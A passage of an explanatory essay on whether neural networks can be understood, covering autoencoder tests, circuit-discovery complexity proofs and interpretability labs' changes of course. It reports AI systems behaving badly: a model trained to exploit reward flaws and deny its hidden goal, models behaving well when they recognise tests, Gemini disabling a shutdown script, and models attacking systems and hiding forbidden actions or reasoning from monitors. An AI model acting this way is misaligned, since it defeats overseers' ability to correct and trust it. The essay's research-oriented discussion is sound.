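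Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored almost as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their features seemed and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing knowledge stored in the model. In one version the features could still move some distance from their random starting directions, so that autoencoder may have learned something. Even so, these scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

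The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares methods on four tasks and five models, which are mostly ordinary trained models but include one from InterpBench. One part of the benchmark scores circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they preserve at different sizes. The other tests whether methods can locate a quantity that the task requires, by checking whether changing the activations at that location changes the model's answer as expected. The best method for the second part was distributed alignment search, in which researchers specify the quantity in advance and train the method to find it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons.

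*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB later that year, reports that combining several methods improved the search for circuits and that more flexible, non-linear methods were substantially better at locating quantities. The second result needs a control, because a more flexible method may score higher either by finding more of what is there or by being able to fit almost anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that methods of this general kind can match an algorithm to a random network. Running the more flexible methods on a randomised model would help to distinguish the two explanations.

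### How closely planted contents resemble learned ones

In the most realistic tests, researchers plant a goal in a full-sized language model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers during training. For example, they gave it documents claiming that those systems favour recipes with chocolate, and it learned to add chocolate to recipes. It also exploited flaws it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, and it usually denied having any such goal.

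Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal by using sparse autoencoders, searching the training data and questioning the model. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. These results are encouraging about what investigators can do with full access, but they are weaker evidence about interpretability in particular, because the successful teams could also search the documents used to train the goal into the model.

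AuditBench, a 2026 successor, extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and uses an AI agent as the investigator. The agent did best with tools that helped it ask the model varied questions, though some tools that look inside the model also helped. Behaviours were easier to detect when models had learned them from documents describing them than when models had learned them from examples. The test's difficulty therefore depends on how the experimenters planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which method most resembles how a model might acquire a bad goal by accident.

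These tests differ from real cases in other ways. The investigators know there is something to find. The planted goal usually comes from a short period of extra training, whereas a goal that a model developed on its own might be spread more widely through its weights. The features in Korznikov and colleagues' test point in independent, random directions, but a real model's features are probably related, as those for cats and dogs would be.

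A method's failure on a network with a known design is good evidence against the method only if that network is easier to interpret than a real one in the ways that matter. Compiled transformers probably are easier, because they are small and tidy. Networks with random features may not be, because a method could fail on them and still work on features with more structure. Success on a known design shows that a method can work, but not that it will work on a network whose contents nobody put there deliberately.

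Still, a planted program, like the chip, has a short description, so if a method misses it, the flaw is in the method. Researchers can change the method and try again the same afternoon, which neuroscientists have rarely been able to do.

### Models that go out of date

Neuroscientists have one advantage over AI researchers in that brains stay much the same. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations still describe the squid's nerve fibre, and a student can add to what Hubel and Wiesel learned about cats in 1962. AI companies replace their leading models within months. The network that Olah and his collaborators know unit by unit dates from 2014, and GPT-2 small dates from 2019. Even Korznikov and colleagues, writing in 2026, tested their autoencoders on two small models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

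If someone keeps an old model's weights, researchers can still check explanations of it in a way that they can't for a dead animal's brain. They can also rerun an automated method on a new model much faster than they could repeat years of work on a new species. But a new model usually differs from the last in its size, design and training data, not just in its random starting weights. If a company replaces its model every six months and a detailed explanation takes a year, researchers will finish after the model has been replaced and will have to show that the explanation also holds for the new one.

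## Whether complexity itself prevents understanding

If the complexity explanation is right, full access and well-tested methods won't be enough, because there is no short description to find.

### Rules with and without a shortcut

Park's essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, relies on computational irreducibility, the idea that the fastest way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. Two rules for colouring squares illustrate this. Both start with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle, and colour each new row based on the one above it. Under the first rule, a square is black if exactly one of the two squares diagonally above it is black. We don't need to draw the rows to find the colour of the middle square in row one million. The pattern starts out symmetrical and the rule keeps it that way, so the two squares diagonally above the middle square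 always match, and the middle square is white in every row after the first.

The second rule is called Rule 30. A square becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the square itself and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and looks random from there on. In 2019 Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea of computational irreducibility, offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing this column. So irreducibility is hard to establish even for a rule that fits in one sentence. Park nevertheless treats it as established for brains interacting with their surroundings, and as plausible for advanced AI.

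Park's reasons come from ecology, where nobody can list in advance which features of the surroundings will matter, the parts interact in complicated ways, and the system can create situations that never existed before. Park expects the same of AI agents acting in the world. Reading every weight wouldn't help researchers understand the surroundings, so Park thinks easier access will bring only a "moderate increase" in the rate of progress compared with neuroscience.

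Irreducibility is a milder problem for networks than for brains in one respect, because having to run a system is a severe limit only when nobody can copy it. A network produces a single piece of text through a fixed series of operations, and anyone with the weights can run them in a fraction of a second on as many copies as they like. But Park's point does apply to long tasks, because the model's actions change its surroundings, which then change its next input, and developers can't run a copy of the world.

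### Predictions that don't need the details

Park allows an exception for coarse-grained models, which ignore most of the details. Ecologists can predict roughly which species a forest will contain, though not which tree will fill a particular gap. About half the squares in Rule 30's middle column are black, as far as anyone has checked. Biologists can also explain, without tracing any genes, why most species have about as many males as females. If one sex becomes rarer, parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren, and the balance returns.

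Park expects such predictions to be narrow, and to come from behaviour and general theory rather than from a network's internals. Several readers disagreed in comments on the essay. Erik Jenner pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero without running it, yet someone who roughly knows how it works inside can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find the part of a model that checks whether it is still being tested, change that part's output and see whether the model starts to commit fraud. Jenner called this example unrealistically optimistic, but said that irreducibility does not rule it out.

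Beth Barnes thought the argument proved too much. If brains are irreducible, so are people, yet we can predict a good deal about people from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park fully agreed and said the real point was how hard it is to read someone's intentions from their brain. That is a large concession, because it allows that a complex system can be understood and claims only that its internals are a hard place to look. Park gave the example of evolution. Biologists learned from behaviour, including the use of birth control, that evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than a wish for as many offspring as possible, but they still know little about which genes produce that drive.

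However, behaviour is a poor guide to whether a model is deceptive, which is the possibility that worries people most. Jenner asked how a test could show that a model is deceptive without giving it a real opportunity to deceive. A deceptive model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will look exactly like an honest one, so even partial evidence from inside the model would be valuable.

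Another commenter objected that predictability comes in degrees, whereas a system is either irreducible or not. Chemistry and ecology both use coarse-grained models, but chemists' predictions hold up much better in new conditions. The complexity of networks suggests that interpretability will resemble ecology, but the ease of repeating experiments on them suggests it will be more like chemistry. The commenter also noted that Park sometimes asks for predictions that are likely to hold in new conditions and sometimes for guaranteed ones, which almost no science can offer.

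These replies refute the claim that irreducibility makes interpretability hopeless. They don't answer the point, made in a further comment, that an AI system might cause harm through its effects on the world without representing that harm internally, in which case even a perfect detector of bad intentions would miss it.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a different argument in AI Frontiers, about the length of explanations. They describe a billionfold compression, from a terabyte of weights (a trillion bytes) to a paragraph. The same compression would reduce a 300-page novel to less than a thousandth of one letter. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. They add that people can't fully explain their own decisions either;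 a driver often has no idea why they chose one parking space over the next.

The paragraph limit comes from requiring that an explanation fit into one person's short-term memory, which few explanations in engineering would do. Allowing a 1,000-page manual of about 3 megabytes reduces the ratio to roughly 330,000 to 1. That is still very large, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact limit.

Whether complexity prevents understanding depends on what the explanation has to cover. In a directory of a billion people with random telephone numbers, nobody can shorten the list of numbers, but the method for finding one is simple. The names are in alphabetical order, so a reader can open the directory in the middle, discard the half that doesn't contain the name, and repeat. This takes about 30 steps, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Someone who knows this understands how the directory works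 and can predict what will go wrong if two pages change places, without knowing any of the numbers.

A language model also stores many facts that nobody could derive from a principle, such as Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons. The more of its terabyte these facts take up, the less we can infer about its procedures from the compression argument. Nobody knows what proportion they take up, and a model might contain a million procedures instead of one.

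Hendrycks and Hiscott's better point concerns edge cases, the unusual situations that no general rule covers. Dangerous behaviour often appears in these cases. If an explanation of a model's behaviour is wrong in one case in a million, and people use the model a billion times a day, the explanation will be wrong a thousand times a day. They also quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who warned that looking for explanations can make learners overlook exceptions.

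The compression argument rules out explanations that are both short and complete, but a partial explanation can still be useful. It can show that a particular mechanism produced a particular dangerous answer, because finding one fault doesn't require describing everything else. However, it can't justify a guarantee that a model will never do something.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study high-level representations, meaning patterns of activity across many units, much as meteorologists study pressure and wind instead of individual molecules. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single parts matter less than their organisation. But if compression loses the edge cases, as they argue, then these patterns lose them too. A pattern of 10,000 activations that represents honesty takes up 20 kilobytes at two bytes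 each, which is 50 million times smaller than a terabyte.

The most useful unit of analysis may lie between single features and the whole network. A reader who studied a small language model trained on the writings of Marcus Aurelius commented that 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed individually. Three groups of features that tended to be active together had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature.

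### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a short description exists, it might take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) treated common interpretability questions as mathematical problems and asked how the computation needed to solve them grows with network size. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are networks where each layer feeds the next. Transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons.

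One of their problems is to find a set of units, no larger than a chosen size, that reproduces the network's answer to one input when all other units are silenced. As with GPT-2 small's attention heads, there are far too many sets to try them all. Even a network of 50 units has about 10¹⁵ sets, which would take 36 years to test at a million a second.

A huge number of possibilities doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, gives the example of a road map. The number of routes between two towns can grow exponentially with the number of junctions, yet navigation software finds the shortest one quickly without examining most of them.

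Adolfi and colleagues proved that no comparable trick works on every network unless P = NP. If P = NP, there would also be fast methods for hundreds of other problems that people have tried to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP.

| What researchers want to find | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A small set of units that gives the right answer to one input on its own | Hard |
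| A small set that does so for every possible input | Harder still |
| A small set whose removal changes the answer | Hard |
| A small set whose activations, copied into other runs, carry the answer with them | Hard |
| Units that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Easy |
| A set of any size that gives the right answer to one input, with one unit known to be essential to it | Easy |

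The hard problems remain hard even if the network has few layers or researchers accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest. The difference between the first two rows may explain why some circuits match a model on the inputs researchers tried but not on others.

Ramaswamy had already proved similar results for brains. They hold even if experimenters know the complete connectome or have an exact simulation that they can alter at will, so they support the complexity explanation in a way that slow progress alone can't. Ramaswamy also describes a second limit, on experimental access, because most animals have more neurons than their lives have seconds. A person who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds and some 86 billion neurons, so an experimenter who silenced one neuron a second would test only about 3% of them. Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid this limit by running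 many copies at once, but the first limit still applies to them. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, likewise found that the computation stays hard even with every other obstacle removed.

The problem in the last row of the table is easy because researchers can solve it by repeated halving. They put the units in any order and keep only the first half active. If the behaviour survives, they try the first quarter, and if it fails, the first three quarters. They continue until removing one more unit would make the behaviour fail. Ramaswamy calculates that a brain of 100 billion neurons would need only about 40 such experiments. However, the resulting circuit may contain billions of neurons that do nothing useful.

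Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of ACDC, the method that did best on InterpBench. ACDC tries removing each part of the network in turn and leaves it out if the removal does little harm. This approach suits the easy problem, so ACDC often finds something real, but the result isn't guaranteed to be as small as possible or to work on new inputs.

All these proofs concern the worst case. They show that some networks defeat every fast method, but not how common such networks are. Similar worst-case proofs exist for training. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that it is NP-complete, and so probably hard in the worst case, to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. Yet engineers can now train networks with trillions of weights, because they accept weights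 that are good enough, use far more units than the task needs, and work with data much easier than the worst case.

Adolfi and colleagues consider it possible that interpretability is lucky in the same way, but say that the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree and produce unfaithful circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, because poor methods would give the same results on networks that better methods could explain. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest translating the single-input versions of several hard problems into a standard logic puzzle called satisfiability. Programs for solving it often succeed on large practical cases, although it too is hard in the worst case.

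Researchers may not need the smallest circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested a model on one task, copying a sequence, while varying how common the words were. The circuits it found had different structures but carried out the same computation. Any of them would be enough for someone who wants to know how the model copies.

### Whether brains are easier to understand

Leaving access aside, brains may have a more readable design than artificial networks, although people who compare the two usually assume that brains are harder to understand. The substantia nigra, a small region that supplies dopamine to circuits controlling movement, is in the same place in almost everyone and in other mammals too. When its neurons die, people develop Parkinson's disease. In an artificial network, training can put a function in almost any group of units, spread it across several layers or duplicate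 it, and a second training run may put it somewhere else.

Part of the reason is that a long nerve fibre takes up space, uses energy and delays signals, so evolution favours brains in which neurons that communicate a lot are close together. Genes also guide most of the long-distance wiring before birth, and later learning mainly adjusts local connections. In an ordinary artificial network, a connection takes the same amount of computation whichever two units it joins.

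The contrast isn't absolute. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner and colleagues described an experiment on ferrets. Soon after the ferrets were born, the researchers redirected their visual signals to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets responded to light as if they could see it. Artificial networks also have fixed wiring, because training changes only the strength of their connections. Fixed wiring alone therefore doesn't keep a function in one place.

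Developers can give networks some of the brain's tidiness by charging for distance. In brain-inspired modular training, each unit has a position in space, and the training algorithm minimises

error + λ × sum of (size of weight × length of connection)

where λ sets how much length matters. With λ at 0.01, a connection with a weight of 1 adds 0.01 to the total if it is one step long and 0.05 if it is five steps long. Training therefore keeps a long connection only if it reduces the error enough to pay for itself. Related units end up near each other. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that this made automatic searches for circuits both faster and more accurate.

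Some people are optimistic about understanding AI because brains have proved partly readable. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive electrical stimulation in certain parts of the brain, and in the 1960s doctors reported similar effects in patients. These researchers had crude electrodes and almost no theory, yet they found brain areas that roughly match the everyday idea of reward. Brains are powerful learning systems, so evidently a system can be powerful and still have motives that researchers can partly identify. On this view, developers should be able to build networks that are at least as readable as brains and study them with far better tools.

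Later experiments suggested that such stimulation can make an animal want something without making the animal enjoy it. Anyone who relied on the first interpretation to judge what the animal liked would have been wrong, and a similar mistake about an AI system's goals could be dangerous.

Modularity may also reduce a network's ability. Millidge suggested that if developers built a system with separate parts for knowledge, planning and values, researchers could concentrate on the last two and ignore how it represents ordinary things such as chairs. Park replied that a design modular enough to make interpretation much easier probably wouldn't reach general human-level ability. Nobody has settled this by building a leading model that way.

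If brains are tidier than artificial neural networks, the argument from slow neuroscience becomes stronger in one respect. Neuroscientists have made slow progress even though brain regions stay in the same place from one person to the next, an advantage that interpretability researchers usually lack.

### A theory of how networks learn

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing about training is hidden, and they agree with the complexity explanation that the main challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". But they believe the complexity conceals regularities, and that a theory they call learning mechanics will describe the average behaviour of training, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule.

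One kind of evidence is that simple laws hold across very different networks. As engineers make language models larger, the error often falls according to a power law:

error above the minimum = a × size⁻ᵇ

If b were 0.1, a network ten times as large would have 79% as much avoidable error, and one a thousand times as large would have half as much. People can use this law without interpreting any of the network's weights, but nobody can yet reliably calculate b in advance from theory for realistic networks.

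Another success concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at each width. Theorists who studied infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the training so that the best rate stays nearly constant as width grows. Engineers can then find the rate on a small network and use it on a large one.

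Image generators with different architectures can also produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to the paper, takes such agreement between networks as a sign that their complexity "is not irreducible". This inference is reasonable for what the networks have in common, but it gives no reason to expect a short description of what is specific to one of them.

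Simon and colleagues answer the objection that theorists have already had decades by arguing that deep learning has worked well only recently and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. They also respond to people who expect AI to explain itself first, arguing that anyone who wants humans to oversee AI will need a theory that humans can read.

*Quick Paper Review*, a more sceptical response, finds it easier to believe that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. It notes that engineers could have found the learning-rate method by experiment or with very simple models. More importantly for interpretability, it sees no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithms inside any particular network.

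Simon and colleagues partly agree, since they expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. But they also list as an open question whether training favours simple solutions, and by what measure of simplicity. Theorists have precise answers only for special cases. If training did favour simple solutions in general, trained networks would have shorter descriptions than their size suggests, and there would be less to explain than Hendrycks and Hiscott's terabyte implies.

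A reader of the sceptical review noted that almost anything can behave like a gas under the right conditions, whatever its molecules are, but the force needed to break a piece of metal can depend on the details of that piece. The laws that Simon and colleagues describe are like the gas laws. Whether a particular model will deceive its users may instead depend on the details of that model, just as engineers who need to know the strength of a particular piece of metal still have to inspect it.

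## What interpretability research has achieved with full access

If neuroscience is slow mainly because brains are hard to observe and manipulate, interpretability should have progressed much faster. After about a decade, interpretability researchers have traced some of the steps by which a commercial language model reaches an answer, which nobody has done for a person answering a question. But nobody can fully explain any leading model, and two of the best-known teams no longer treat that as their main goal.

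### Units that respond to unrelated things

The obvious way to explain a network is to find out what each unit does and then how the units work together. This worked at first in InceptionV1, where the car detector draws on wheel detectors, but other units were harder to make sense of. Nick Cammarata, who studied that network with Olah and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the most famous of these units responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the network's last layer, almost no unit was easy to interpret.

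Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Units in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated the units of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median unit got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of a model's units interpretable by its most generous measure.

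The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. Suppose a network has two units but needs to recognise cats, cars and letters. It could represent a cat by the pattern of activations (1, 0), a car by (−0.5, 0.87) and a letter by (−0.5, −0.87), and add the patterns when a picture contains more than one of these. A later unit can calculate a score for cats by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the cat pattern, adding the products and setting a negative total to zero.

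| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat score | Car score | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit means much alone, since −0.5 in unit 1 could come from a car or a letter. Together, the two units correctly identify any one thing that appears by itself. If a cat and a car appear together, the units can still detect them, though at half strength. If all three things appear, their patterns cancel out and the network detects nothing. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. That is plausible for language, because any one sentence involves very few of the concepts a model has learned to represent.

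If networks do this, researchers can measure every unit exactly and still be looking at the wrong things. Attributing neuroscience's slow progress to limited access to the brain gives no reason to expect this difficulty.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the patterns instead of the units. The autoencoder first converts a model's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

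feature strengths = max(0, E × activations + b)

reconstruction = D × feature strengths

E and D are tables of weights, b is a list of adjustments, and D contains one pattern of fixed length for each feature. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the feature strengths

where λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of many features.

The second term separates the mixture. For example, if the activations (1, 0) represent a cat, an autoencoder with a cat feature can rebuild them by using that feature at strength 1. Another autoencoder might have a feature for cat-and-car, (0.5, 0.87), and one for cat-and-letter, (0.5, −0.87). These also add up to (1, 0), but their total strength is 2, so the penalty is twice as large and training favours the cat feature.

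But the same penalty would favour a single feature for cats and cars if the two always appeared together. A sparse autoencoder finds a network's own concepts only if they also rebuild its activations with the smallest penalty. Nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to check this against. In the tests described earlier, most autoencoders missed most of the planted features.

### Tracing the steps behind one answer

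In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for working out how features combine to produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it in these steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's ordinary units. The substitute resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what each layer of units passes on.
2. Run the substitute on one prompt and add a correction wherever it differs from the original, so that both give the same output.
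3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection between them.
4. Discard the features and connections that contribute little. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand and label the groups.
6. Change those features in the original model and check that its behaviour changes as expected.

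An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps leading to one output. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut, which suggests that the model did not rely on a memorised answer alone. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

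The researchers also studied how the model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Changing these features at the line break altered the final word, but changing them at other points had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

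These are explanations of mechanisms, and they passed tests that could have refuted them, but they are also the best cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their published cases a biased sample.

Part of the gap comes from the substitute. Ameisen and colleagues found that, without corrections, the best substitute for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than average because they had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. The corrections restore the right output, but nobody can interpret them. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it can show what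 information moved from one word to another but not why. Size is also a problem, because a graph often still has tens of thousands of connections after the fourth step.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the method was useful in practice by trying to detect when someone is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. Using Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, they compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which used all the activations at one place in the model.

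Some of the 4,046 training prompts disguised a harmful request with a jailbreak, a trick meant to get round the model's safety training. Others included harmful text but asked something innocent about it, such as how many words it contained. The important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks not seen in training. Smith and colleagues hoped that a few meaningful features would work better on new tricks than a probe, which might pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

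Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the autoencoder's features. It was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder lost relevant information.

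The autoencoder did help the researchers notice that harmful and harmless prompts in the dataset differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, which they corrected before the comparison. But even this may not require an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods, both at finding such flaws and at several kinds of probing.

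The experiment doesn't show that models lack clear concepts. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a single concept for the model. If so, the autoencoder could be working properly and the probe could be combining many concepts. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, but that simple methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

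In December 2025 the team announced its turn to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had found the progress of ambitious reverse engineering disappointing, including its own, and it listed several obstacles:

- Superposition may spread a concept across layers as well as across units.
- Autoencoders leave a significant error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- Models partly repair themselves when researchers remove a part, which muddies the results.
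- Models now produce long chains of reasoning and use tools, so their behaviour depends on many runs of the network instead of one.

None of these problems comes from limited access. The team still thought ambitious reverse engineering was a reasonable bet for some researchers and might work with more time.

Anthropic has put interpretability to practical use in safety testing. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between its activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use. When they subtracted this difference from its activations during the safety tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They understood little of how the model recognised a test, and autoencoder features had worked no better than this subtraction.

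In another case the team did not need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether the task or the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

### A network with 432 parameters

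People who still want complete explanations could start with networks much smaller than Claude or Gemini. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of them from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, mostly weights). The largest network that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they still can't fully explain one with 432.

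The network's 432 numbers fit on one page. Researchers can see all of them and know what task the network performs, and the network is far too small to store a large body of facts. This is the closest the field has to a pure test of access, and full access wasn't enough to understand the network. Similarly, in studies of lobster circuits, researchers often knew every number but the source of the rhythm remained unclear.

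Hilton's standard for full understanding is strict, however. Other researchers have tried to fully understand small networks, such as ones that do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Hilton still doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the networks in this collection, at least by this standard. The centre's failed attempt was also the work of a few people. Hilton thinks the field has invested too little in fully understanding slightly complex models and too much in partly understanding enormous ones.

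### Tools that turn activations into text

In 2026 Anthropic tried a different approach by having a language model describe activations in ordinary English. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a human brain, since both carry information that people can't easily decode.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the tool from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives an activation pattern and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the pattern. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the pattern accurately. The researchers measured success by

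fraction explained = 1 − (squared error ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt patterns give an error of 3, the fraction explained is 0.7. Their tools reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary text summaries, then penalised the first copy for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

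The descriptions were useful but unreliable, often getting the theme right and the details wrong. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words. They also repeated the rhyme experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again found "rabbit" at the line break. They changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

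The tool's most convincing result was that it helped explain a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case the question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

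Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a possible test when its output doesn't mention one. They can't check such findings directly, since nobody knows what the model represents about its situation. But the signs appeared more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

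In a further trial, AI agents investigated the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Agents with the new tool found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents without it, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. Their success partly answers an earlier doubt, because the successful human teams had been able to search the documents that planted the goal.

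The Jacobian lens is a second tool for reading out concepts from the middle layers of a model. Researchers calculate how small changes in a layer's activations would affect later results, and average these effects over many positions in many texts. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings.

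Both tools identify information that a model holds at some point, but they don't explain how the model uses it in its calculations. Similarly, the speech implant described earlier translates a man's brain activity into words without explaining how his brain chose them. With a language model, however, researchers can test a reading within minutes by changing the activation and running the model again.

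### Anthropic's change of course

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's team had also set aside the goal of fully explaining networks. Its long-term aim had been to divide networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but Lindsey reports that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the past year. The reasons given in the update mostly concern the urgency of safety work, not whether people can understand networks.

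Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to find out why. Monitoring models by reading what they write is also getting harder. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These reasons would apply even if full explanation were going well.

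The team's newer tools translate activations into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools to check its models in everyday use. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team is also trying to describe models at several levels of abstraction, which is close to what He and colleagues recommended when they applied Marr's levels to artificial networks.

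### Whether units were readable all along

Most of this work set out to solve the problem of superposition. In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for it, and that most units make sense if people look at them properly.

The essay revisits a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog units. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later units to recover. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

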